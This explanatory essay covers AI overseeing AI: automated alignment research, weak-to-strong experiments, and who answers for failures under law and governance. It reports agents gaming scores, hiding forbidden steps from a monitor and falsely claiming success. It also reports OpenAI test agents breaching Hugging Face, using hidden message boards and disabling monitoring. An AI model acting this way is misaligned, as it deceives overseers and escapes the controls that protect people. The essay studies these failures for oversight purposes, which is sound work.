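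The arithmetic partly supports both sides. If each of 100 steps succeeded 99% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 37% of the time. But when overseers have a large enough advantage, two moderate steps are safer than one big one, so a longer chain isn't always worse. The policeman's option to stop also matters, and the calculation by Engels and colleagues doesn't include it. A chain that stops because an overseer reports that it can't judge the next system doesn't deliver that system, but it also avoids putting a dangerous one in charge. This is an advantage if overseers can recognize when they can't judge a system.

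The claim that mistakes would be unrecoverable is harder to answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that in most fields, later research or experience exposes errors people missed at first, but alignment researchers can't rely on this. But an overseer's mistake is often recoverable when the worker agent can do only limited damage. If a monitor misses a bad change to a copy of the invoice software, the firm can restore the original. The objection is much stronger for a chain that produces systems more capable than people and gives them broad powers.

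In the comments, Wentworth narrowed the objection to plans that rely mainly on one AI restraining another for safety. An AI overseer might be a reasonable addition to a plan that had already solved the hard parts by other means, such as a much better understanding of what goes on inside models. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to AI research assistants, because a person stays involved and can catch their mistakes, though this assumes the person can still tell good research from bad.

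## Letting AI agents do alignment research

When AI only assists with research, a person stays in charge. Several prominent researchers expect that to be too slow. They want AI agents to take over most of the work of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. This is the most ambitious version of controlling autonomy with more autonomy, because the agents would have to discover how to make other AI systems safe, including systems more capable than themselves.

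### Superalignment and its successors

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing a business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. People would only have to build an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones, rather than solve the whole problem.

A year later this became company policy. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the automated researcher's work and align superintelligence step by step. The company gave the team four years and 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The plan included deliberately training misaligned models to test whether the team's methods would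 detect them.

The team collapsed before the four years were up, but the idea survived. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic.

Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, gave the idea its most careful defence. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes the general case for using AI to make AI safer. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published a month later, applies that case to alignment research and lists the ways automating that research could fail.

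### The bootstrapping argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Making superintelligent AI safe may take more work than people can do in time.
2. An AI researcher about as good as the best human experts is easier to align than a superintelligent system.
3. People can check its research well enough to rely on it.
4. It can align a slightly more capable successor, which can align the next one, and so on.

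Carlsmith supports the first premise by comparing two feedback loops. More capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, and it could also speed up the research that makes AI safe. If only the first loop runs while safety depends on "slow, scarce humans", safety research will fall behind. This assumes that nobody slows the first loop. Carlsmith would also like to slow it, but doubts people can do so for long.

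The argument for the second premise is almost purely logical. Building an aligned human-level researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the researcher. They might be able to build only the researcher, so building it first is at least as promising as building the superintelligence directly. But both could still be beyond people's ability.

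In support of the third premise, Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, "including alignment research". Much of the disagreement about the plan is over this claim. The fourth premise makes the plan a chain of overseers, so failures can compound.

The plan allows people to stay involved. Carlsmith distinguishes having an AI that can do top-level alignment research from a "hand-off", after which people play no meaningful part in keeping that research safe or good. People could keep evaluating the research as agents produce it and step in only when they find a problem.

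### Whether the researcher must already be safe

The obvious objection is that the plan is circular. Transformer quotes Carlsmith as saying that AI systems capable enough to help much with safety "would also be in a position to disempower humanity". People would therefore have to solve a good part of the alignment problem before using these systems to solve it.

The best reply is that starting the process takes less trust than finishing it. A software firm can let a new programmer fix bugs on a copy of its code without giving her the password to the live database. Similarly, a developer might trust an agent to run experiments on small models in a sandbox long before it would trust a superintelligence with broad powers. The plan would be circular only if the agent had to be as well aligned as the superintelligence.

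Carlsmith also considers getting useful research from scheming agents, which secretly pursue goals of their own. Such agents might sabotage the research or withhold their best ideas. Carlsmith finds this option "quite scary", and it would need very good checks on the research itself.

So the circularity can be avoided in principle, but someone has to decide when an agent is aligned enough to begin. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they have no standard tests for whether a system is ready for this work, and that they knew of no public benchmark or agreement about what "good enough" would mean. A developer that starts anyway is relying on its own judgement about the first step, and every later step depends on that judgement.

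### Convincing research that is wrong

The plan could also fail without sabotage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. Each generation of agents helps produce a safety assessment of the next, including an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. A convincing assessment that contains a serious mistake could lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

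The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, which have a clear test of success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The tasks to worry about are fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge. One possible example is deciding how much a laboratory honesty test reveals about a more capable model in deployment.

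People make mistakes on such tasks too, but agents' mistakes are probably harder to find. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the errors people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could learn that it is being tested for scheming.

Even a collection of sound papers can lead to a false conclusion if they all rely on the same false assumption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and agents then write ten papers suggesting that it isn't. If each paper's result is twice as likely for a harmless model as for a scheming one, and the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption about how models behave, that there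 is still a 10% chance this assumption is false, and that the papers provide no evidence either way if it is. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, or fifty times as high.

Carlsmith replies by sorting research according to how people check it. In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can do little but think about it, and humanity's record there is much weaker. A lot of alignment research is normal science, and agents could do an enormous amount of that first and use it to test and improve methods for checking conceptual work.

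Other industries will also need ways to check AI research, so alignment researchers won't have to develop them alone. Carlsmith concedes that those methods may arrive too late.

This is a good reply to the claim that automated research would be useless, but it is less reassuring about the final safety assessment. Somebody still has to decide what thousands of experiments on today's models imply about a model that doesn't exist yet, and that decision is fuzzy however good the experiments are.

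### The objections of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the plan is hopeless. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that solving alignment requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. It adds that an AI able to supply that understanding would be smart enough to be "dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". If so, the second premise fails, because no AI would be capable enough to do the job and still limited enough to be safe.

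The best reply is that the first AI agents to do alignment research may not need to be geniuses. They could run a very large number of ordinary experiments that a competent person could also do, but more slowly. Carlsmith adds that an AI able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as top experts. So someone will probably have a capable enough AI researcher for at least some time before humans lose control. This doesn't show that the AI would be safe to use during that time. People disagree mostly about whether a lot of ordinary work can solve alignment or whether it needs a major new insight, and nobody knows which is true.

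Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute the third premise. They think people can't tell correct alignment solutions from incorrect ones, and that researchers have failed to do so even when people wrote every plan, nobody was trying to deceive anyone, and there were years to think. If people keep asking an AI for new plans until they can't find a flaw in one, that plan can still have flaws.

When sound proposals are rare, most of those that reviewers accept can be unsound, just as most of a monitor's alarms can be false when misbehaviour is rare. If one proposal in 100 is sound, and reviewers accept every sound one but also 5% of the rest, only about one in six accepted proposals will be sound. Generating a million proposals instead of 100 doesn't change that proportion, which would improve only with better reviewers or better proposals.

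One answer is that reviewers can test many proposals on existing models as well as read them. Carlsmith also points out that automated research would be valuable even if it never produced a solution, because it could provide evidence of danger that helps justify stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would listen. They imagine an AI openly warning its developers that it will betray them, and the developers training it to stop saying so.

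### Four levels of automation

How much people would have to check depends on how much of the research they hand over. *Automation collapse*, by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, describes three levels of automation and sets aside a fourth.

| Level | Who designs the safety method | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, with AI filling in details | Their own understanding of the method |
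| 2 | AI | Tests of the systems that the method produces |
| 3 | AI | Tests, and their own reading of the AI's methods and arguments |
| 4 | AI | The AI's judgement of when it is right |

Level 2 would let people judge AI-written research by whether the resulting systems pass their tests, without understanding the method. Passing a test is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would have failed it. Somebody has to argue for that in advance, and the argument has to cover the agent, its working environment and the tests together. People who can make this argument have in effect designed a safety method themselves and left the details to AI, which is level 1.

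Irving, Korbak and Hilton call this a collapse, but they don't consider it a reason to give up, because the work might still go much faster. They argue that an automated scheme needs as much scrutiny as one that people wrote by hand. Level 3 avoids the collapse only if people can follow the AI's reasoning. They also suggest that anyone with a good argument for a highly automated scheme should look for a simpler version, which might work with weaker models that are easier to trust.

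### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers can't yet test whether people can supervise a superintelligence, but they can test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. The stronger model consistently did better than the small one, even though it could have learned to copy the small model's mistakes. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

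This can happen because the strong model already knows a lot. A model that can write complicated code probably has some sense of whether the code does what the user asked, so the teacher only has to indicate which question to answer. Similarly, a pupil can learn what kind of answer an exam requires from a marker who sometimes makes mistakes.

To measure success, researchers compare three scores: the weak teacher's (*W*), the strong student's after learning from the teacher (*S*), and the strong model's after training on correct answers (*C*). The performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also writes out as a formula, is

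(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75%, and the same model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, which let its answers differ from the teacher's. Results were much worse when the models predicted which chatbot replies people would prefer, and no method worked in every setting. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that, in image recognition, the share recovered falls as the gap between teacher and student widens. That is discouraging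 because the gap between people and a superintelligence could be very wide.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their tests may be too easy. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little practice at imitating a small model. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, and no such text will exist for abilities no person has.

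### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to Claude. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own sandbox. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code with one another. They could submit answers as often as they liked to a remote server, which returned the share of the gap they had recovered. The teacher and the student were small public models, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

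Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

Some of the agents' ideas were unlike anything the researchers would have tried. One method, which scored 0.75, trained the student on the half of the teacher's labels that best fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples internally.

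The agents made less progress when the researchers imposed a fixed sequence of steps, because the agents could no longer run a small experiment before committing to a large one. But they benefited from having different starting points. Without these, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people.

The comparison with people favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could see their score after every attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting that particular test. Even so, the difference is very large for $18,000.

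Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the methods performed on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human score. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its products, and found no significant improvement. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

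### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding, where the student was supposed to judge whether programs worked, agents ran the programs instead. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest.

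The researchers hadn't predicted any of this. They changed the setup to prevent it, but the agents found new tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and says that any use of automated researchers will need tests the agents can't tamper with and people who inspect both results and methods.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, found less cheating. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten common faults in small models, such as deception, revealing private information and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Their score combined three to five public tests and was zero if any one of them showed no improvement. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents hadn't known about, and the gains held on models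 up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step from the AI monitor that had to approve their code. That monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

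For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 0.03, the top score would be about 0.08 too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

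### What agents can and can't yet do

As of late 2026, agents can write the code for an alignment experiment, run it and plot the results. Developers also use AI to interpret models' internals, monitor their reasoning and audit them before release. Transformer places all of this at the first level of automation. Anthropic's two experiments belong at the second, because the agents invented the methods and people judged them mainly by test results.

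Agents have also begun to work on aligning leading models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. They caution that these scores don't measure alignment as a whole.

Deciding what to measure is still largely a human job. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play "a pivotal role", particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from a person's idea, which seems to conflict with this finding, but those agents already had good tests to work towards. People may add little to the search for a higher score and still be essential for choosing which score is worth raising. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that agents aren't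 good enough at locating cheating in a piece of research, which they would need to do to check one another.

Anthropic says its result is "certainly not a sign" that AI models have become general-purpose alignment scientists, because it chose a problem with a single objective measure of success. With such a measure, agents can try 150 methods and keep the best, so they don't need to know in advance which ideas are good. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for poor research judgement. That could be true where every idea gets a reliable score, but on questions without one, the agents would need good judgement.

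A score also makes cheating easier to catch. Anthropic's researchers knew the right answers and could see when a method ignored the teacher. On fuzzy work, an agent only has to persuade its reviewers, and agents already sometimes misreport their work when they can't succeed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible.

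Anthropic hopes the research itself will help bridge this gap. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked everywhere, developers could use them to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as whether a research project is worth doing. But someone would have to judge that work independently to find out whether the training had succeeded. They couldn't use the share of the performance gap recovered, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

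*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests two partial substitutes. Researchers could test whether agents help non-experts reach the right conclusion on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. Or they could give agents the records of a research project that finished after the agents' training data ends, and compare the agents' conclusions with the project's findings. Either would be better evidence than another high score on a crisp task, although both are limited to questions that people have already settled.

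## Who answers for a failure when an AI did the overseeing

Sooner or later an AI overseer will approve something it should have stopped, and the people harmed will want an explanation and probably compensation. The overseer can generate an explanation, but it has no money, no job to lose and no standing in court. Someone else has to answer for its mistakes, and it is often unclear who.

Part of the confusion comes from treating responsibility, accountability and liability as the same thing. A person is responsible for a harm if it resulted from what she did or failed to do, in a way that makes blame appropriate. She is accountable if she has to explain what happened and bear the consequences. She is liable if the law makes her pay compensation or a penalty. Someone can be one of these without being all three. An employer may be liable for a driver's accident although no manager did anything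 wrong, and a minister may have to account to parliament for the mistake of an official she has never met.

### A mistake that everyone approved

Suppose the software firm hosts invoices for small businesses. While fixing the date bug, its coding agent also writes a script to remove duplicate invoices, but the script mistakes some real invoices for duplicates. An AI overseer, which the firm bought from another company, reads the transcript and judges the change safe. It reports in its summary that the change corrects invoice dates, removes duplicates and passes all tests. An employee reads the summary and approves the change. Overnight the script deletes 3,000 real invoices, and some customers can no longer prove what they are owed.

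Suppose also that the firm's agents propose 200 changes a day, that one in 500 is dangerous, and that the overseer misses 10% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous change gets past the overseer about once every 25 working days, or ten times a year. The employee reads about 5,000 reassuring summaries for each one that hides a dangerous change. At two minutes each, reading a day's summaries takes her nearly seven hours.

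| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent's model | How often its agents exceeded their instructions in tests | Train agents to ask before deleting records, and publish the failure rate |
| The firm, as deployer | That the agent could delete invoices, and how much one employee had to approve | Withhold that permission, keep backups, or give her fewer changes to review |
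| Overseer's supplier | How often the overseer missed dangerous changes in its own tests | Publish the miss rate, and make every summary list what the change deletes |
| The employee | What the summary said | Ask for the transcript, or refuse to approve |

The firm could have used the cheapest and most effective remedy, a recent backup, which would have made the deletion only a nuisance. The supplier's share of the responsibility depends on what it told the firm. It bears much more if it sold the overseer as a replacement for reading the changes than if it published the miss rate and warned customers to check deletions themselves.

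The supplier's own tests might not have revealed the problem, because an overseer that works in one place can fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The business did much better in Anthropic's own offices with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as "CEO". But when the Wall Street Journal hosted the same setup, the business lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

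### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. When a machine changes its behaviour through learning, nobody may be able to predict what it will do, so blaming anyone seems unfair. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

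In the invoice case, the firm could have worked out that about ten dangerous changes would get past its overseer each year, even though nobody foresaw that the script would delete real invoices. It couldn't have known which changes those would be, but a haulage company can't know which of its lorries will crash either, and it still has to check the brakes. Anyone who can estimate how often a type of failure will happen, and can do something about it, has enough foresight to be responsible. Matthias's gap is more troubling when nobody had any reason to expect that kind of failure.

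The invoice case raises a different problem because each party can blame another. The developer expected its customers to add safeguards. The supplier left the final decision to a person. The employee relied on the overseer, and the firm bought both systems from specialists. Each excuse is partly true. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many hands" problem and argues that requiring companies to disclose information to one another doesn't adequately address it. An AI overseer makes the problem worse by adding another company and another check for everyone else to rely on.

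### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually find someone to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a person who had little control over it. She called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

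The employee who approved the script is an obvious person to blame, because she made the last decision before the damage. But the summary gave her no sign that this change differed from the thousands before it, and the firm had given her two minutes to decide. If the firm replaces her, the next dangerous change will still arrive in about 25 working days.

A person who approves an AI's work can still be to blame for a failure. If the summary had said that the script would delete 3,000 invoices and she had approved it without asking why, she would deserve some of the blame. Blaming her is fair only if she had enough information to spot the problem, enough time to think about it, and the authority to say no without suffering for it.

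AI companies often place people at a different point. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, monitors review transcripts of the companies' own agents, and people then judge whatever the monitors flag. If a monitor passes a bad transcript, no person sees it. This arrangement avoids scapegoating a reviewer, but it also means no individual approved the action, so it is even more important to settle in advance who answers for what the monitor misses.

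### Answering without being at fault

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a way to settle who answers for such a failure. They argue that human oversight can't consist only of watching an agent act. Stopping the agent at every step defeats the purpose of using one, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal the harm too late. So the person in charge (the "principal") should also do much of her work before the agent starts.

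Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. She sets out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her, such as when a message concerns unpublished work. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises her instructions. Human managers can leave a lot unsaid because their staff pick up an organisation's values through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues think people have to make those values explicit for an agent.

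Since the principal had this opportunity to take precautions, she owes an explanation if something goes wrong, even if she wasn't at fault. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability". It requires her to give reasons to the people affected, but not to accept blame. In the invoice case, the firm would have to tell its customers why it let an agent delete records and why it trusted the overseer. If it has no good answers, the customers will learn that it was at fault as well as answerable.

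Baum and colleagues also distinguish four places where the principal's intentions can fail to govern what the agent does: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the invoice case, a failure at any of them could have led to the deletion. The firm may never have said that customers' records were off limits. It may have said so in a form that didn't reach the agent. The agent may have received the rule and broken it. Or nobody may have acted when earlier logs showed the agent deleting things it shouldn't. A customer who asks for an explanation should be told which of these happened.

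One objection to strict answerability is that it is unfair to the unlucky. Two firms may take the same precautions, but only the one whose agent deletes something has to explain itself. This unfairness is acceptable if the firm only has to give an explanation, but much more serious if people treat every explanation as a confession.

A more practical danger is that a firm could name its reviewer as the principal and make her a crumple zone again. The proposal works only if the principal is whoever actually decides what agents may do and how much checking they get. Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of human control with a similar requirement. At least one person involved in designing or running the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take responsibility for it, and the employee with her 200 summaries does not meet that requirement.

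### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

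The duty doesn't apply yet, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, it won't cover many agents. As *Regulating AI Agents* explains, a system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that fixes invoice software probably wouldn't qualify, even though it can delete a business's records.

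Where the Act does apply, it divides duties among the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this division suits products whose risks stay fairly stable after sale. But an agent may do something on the organisation's computers that neither company tested. Each party also lacks information that others have, such as how the developer trained the agent or which permissions the organisation gave it.

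The AI Act regulates how companies make and use AI, but it doesn't decide who compensates a victim. A separate 2024 EU directive lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product, including software, without proving that anybody was careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and lost data counts only if they didn't use it for professional purposes. The businesses that lost their invoices would therefore have to rely on their contracts with the firm or on ordinary negligence law, where it again matters who could have done what.

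International guidance is broader but not binding. Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 worked out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including human oversight, traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent. They acknowledged that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. They also warned that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight, and made better verification methods a research priority.

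### Whether an AI overseer counts as human oversight

The simplest argument against accepting an AI as the overseer is that Article 14 refers to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. If an AI overseer were enough, a company could meet a duty of human oversight without involving a human. The article also requires people to guard against relying too much on a system's output, and a person who approves another AI's summaries may be relying on them too much. Another reason to require a person is that they can be questioned after a failure and have something to lose.

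Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it doesn't require people to work unaided. It lets the measures vary with a system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, auto mode caught far more of them than the human testers did. A rule that kept AI out of the process might make oversight entirely human but leave people less protected. Baum and colleagues argue that setting an agent's limits in advance may be in line with Article 14, and an AI overseer could help enforce those limits.

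The second argument shows that an AI overseer can help a person meet the duty, but not that it can meet the duty for her. To meet it, she must realistically be able to reach a different conclusion from the overseer's. The employee in the invoice case could not, because everything she knew came from the overseer. If the agent had been a high-risk system, her approval would probably have been human oversight in name only.

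The firm could change that without making her read transcripts. Ordinary software could hold back only the changes that would delete records, and list the records each one would delete. She might then have five changes to consider in a day instead of 200, with evidence that didn't come from the overseer. Courts are unlikely to rule soon on whether this would be enough, since the duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

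### "Rogue" agents and the company that runs them

News reports often described the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as having "gone rogue". *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) objects that this description attributes the breach to the agents' autonomy and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. OpenAI trained the agents, ran the test and gave them considerable freedom to choose their methods. Singh argues that the companies that build and use agents remain responsible for keeping them within limits, even when nobody anticipates a particular action.

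The incident's history supports this. Weeks before the breach, OpenAI's security staff discovered that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the weakness they had found, the tests resumed, and the agents set up another board.

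Singh compares this to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which technical problems became acceptable because people had repeatedly judged the risks manageable. Singh proposes a safety team that sees the findings of both research and security staff and can refuse to let a test restart. OpenAI would also have to record its reasons for any restart so others could examine them later.

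The AI overseer played a small part in this failure. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but that monitoring wasn't running during the tests. People did notice a warning sign, but it didn't reach anyone who understood it and could act on it, and a better monitor would not have fixed that problem.

Calling the agents "rogue" is partly accurate, since many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. But that description doesn't settle who has to answer for what they did. If a dog gets out through a broken fence and bites someone, its owner can still be asked to answer for the fence, even though nobody told the dog to bite.

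### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. If a court agreed, it would be hard to argue that there was a responsibility gap.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The defendants are the company and the foundation behind it, so the suit does not place the blame on any individual employee.

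California relies on two laws that are not specific to AI. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with a community's shared rights. The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

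OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reports that the company claims to have made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing independent reports. The shared difficulty is a good reason for common rules but a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

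Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This use of the disclosure is legitimate, but a company that expects its admissions to appear in a lawsuit may look less hard for failures or describe them more vaguely. One way to avoid this is to have outsiders look for the failures.

### Testing what developers claim about their monitors

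Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

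Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already have inspectors on site. The first embedded assessment of an AI developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

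In November 2026 monika_j and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposed that embedded evaluators test six claims about monitoring. The first three are that monitors run wherever the company uses agents internally, that they would detect a model operating inside the company but outside its controls, and that they deserve trust. The third is far from obvious when developers build the monitors from their own models. The proposal also covers whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately, but not sandboxes or other ways of limiting the damage.

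Separate claims are useful because a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. Suppose monitors cover 80% of agents' activity and flag 90% of the misbehaviour they see, and staff respond properly to 70% of those flags. The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, but it would deal properly with only about half of all misbehaviour (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504). In OpenAI's tests before the breach, the monitoring that would have raised the alarm had no coverage, so its capability made no difference.

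Written claims also make it easier to hold a company to account. A developer that has said its monitors cover every internal agent can't later say that coverage was nobody's job. But a developer might agree to test only claims it expects to be confirmed, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have enough freedom to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. They also want a named senior employee to be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious concerns to go to the board or, if that fails, to the government.

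Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### OpenAI's first agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether reasoning about undermining safeguards would be detectable. METR has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors.

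Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

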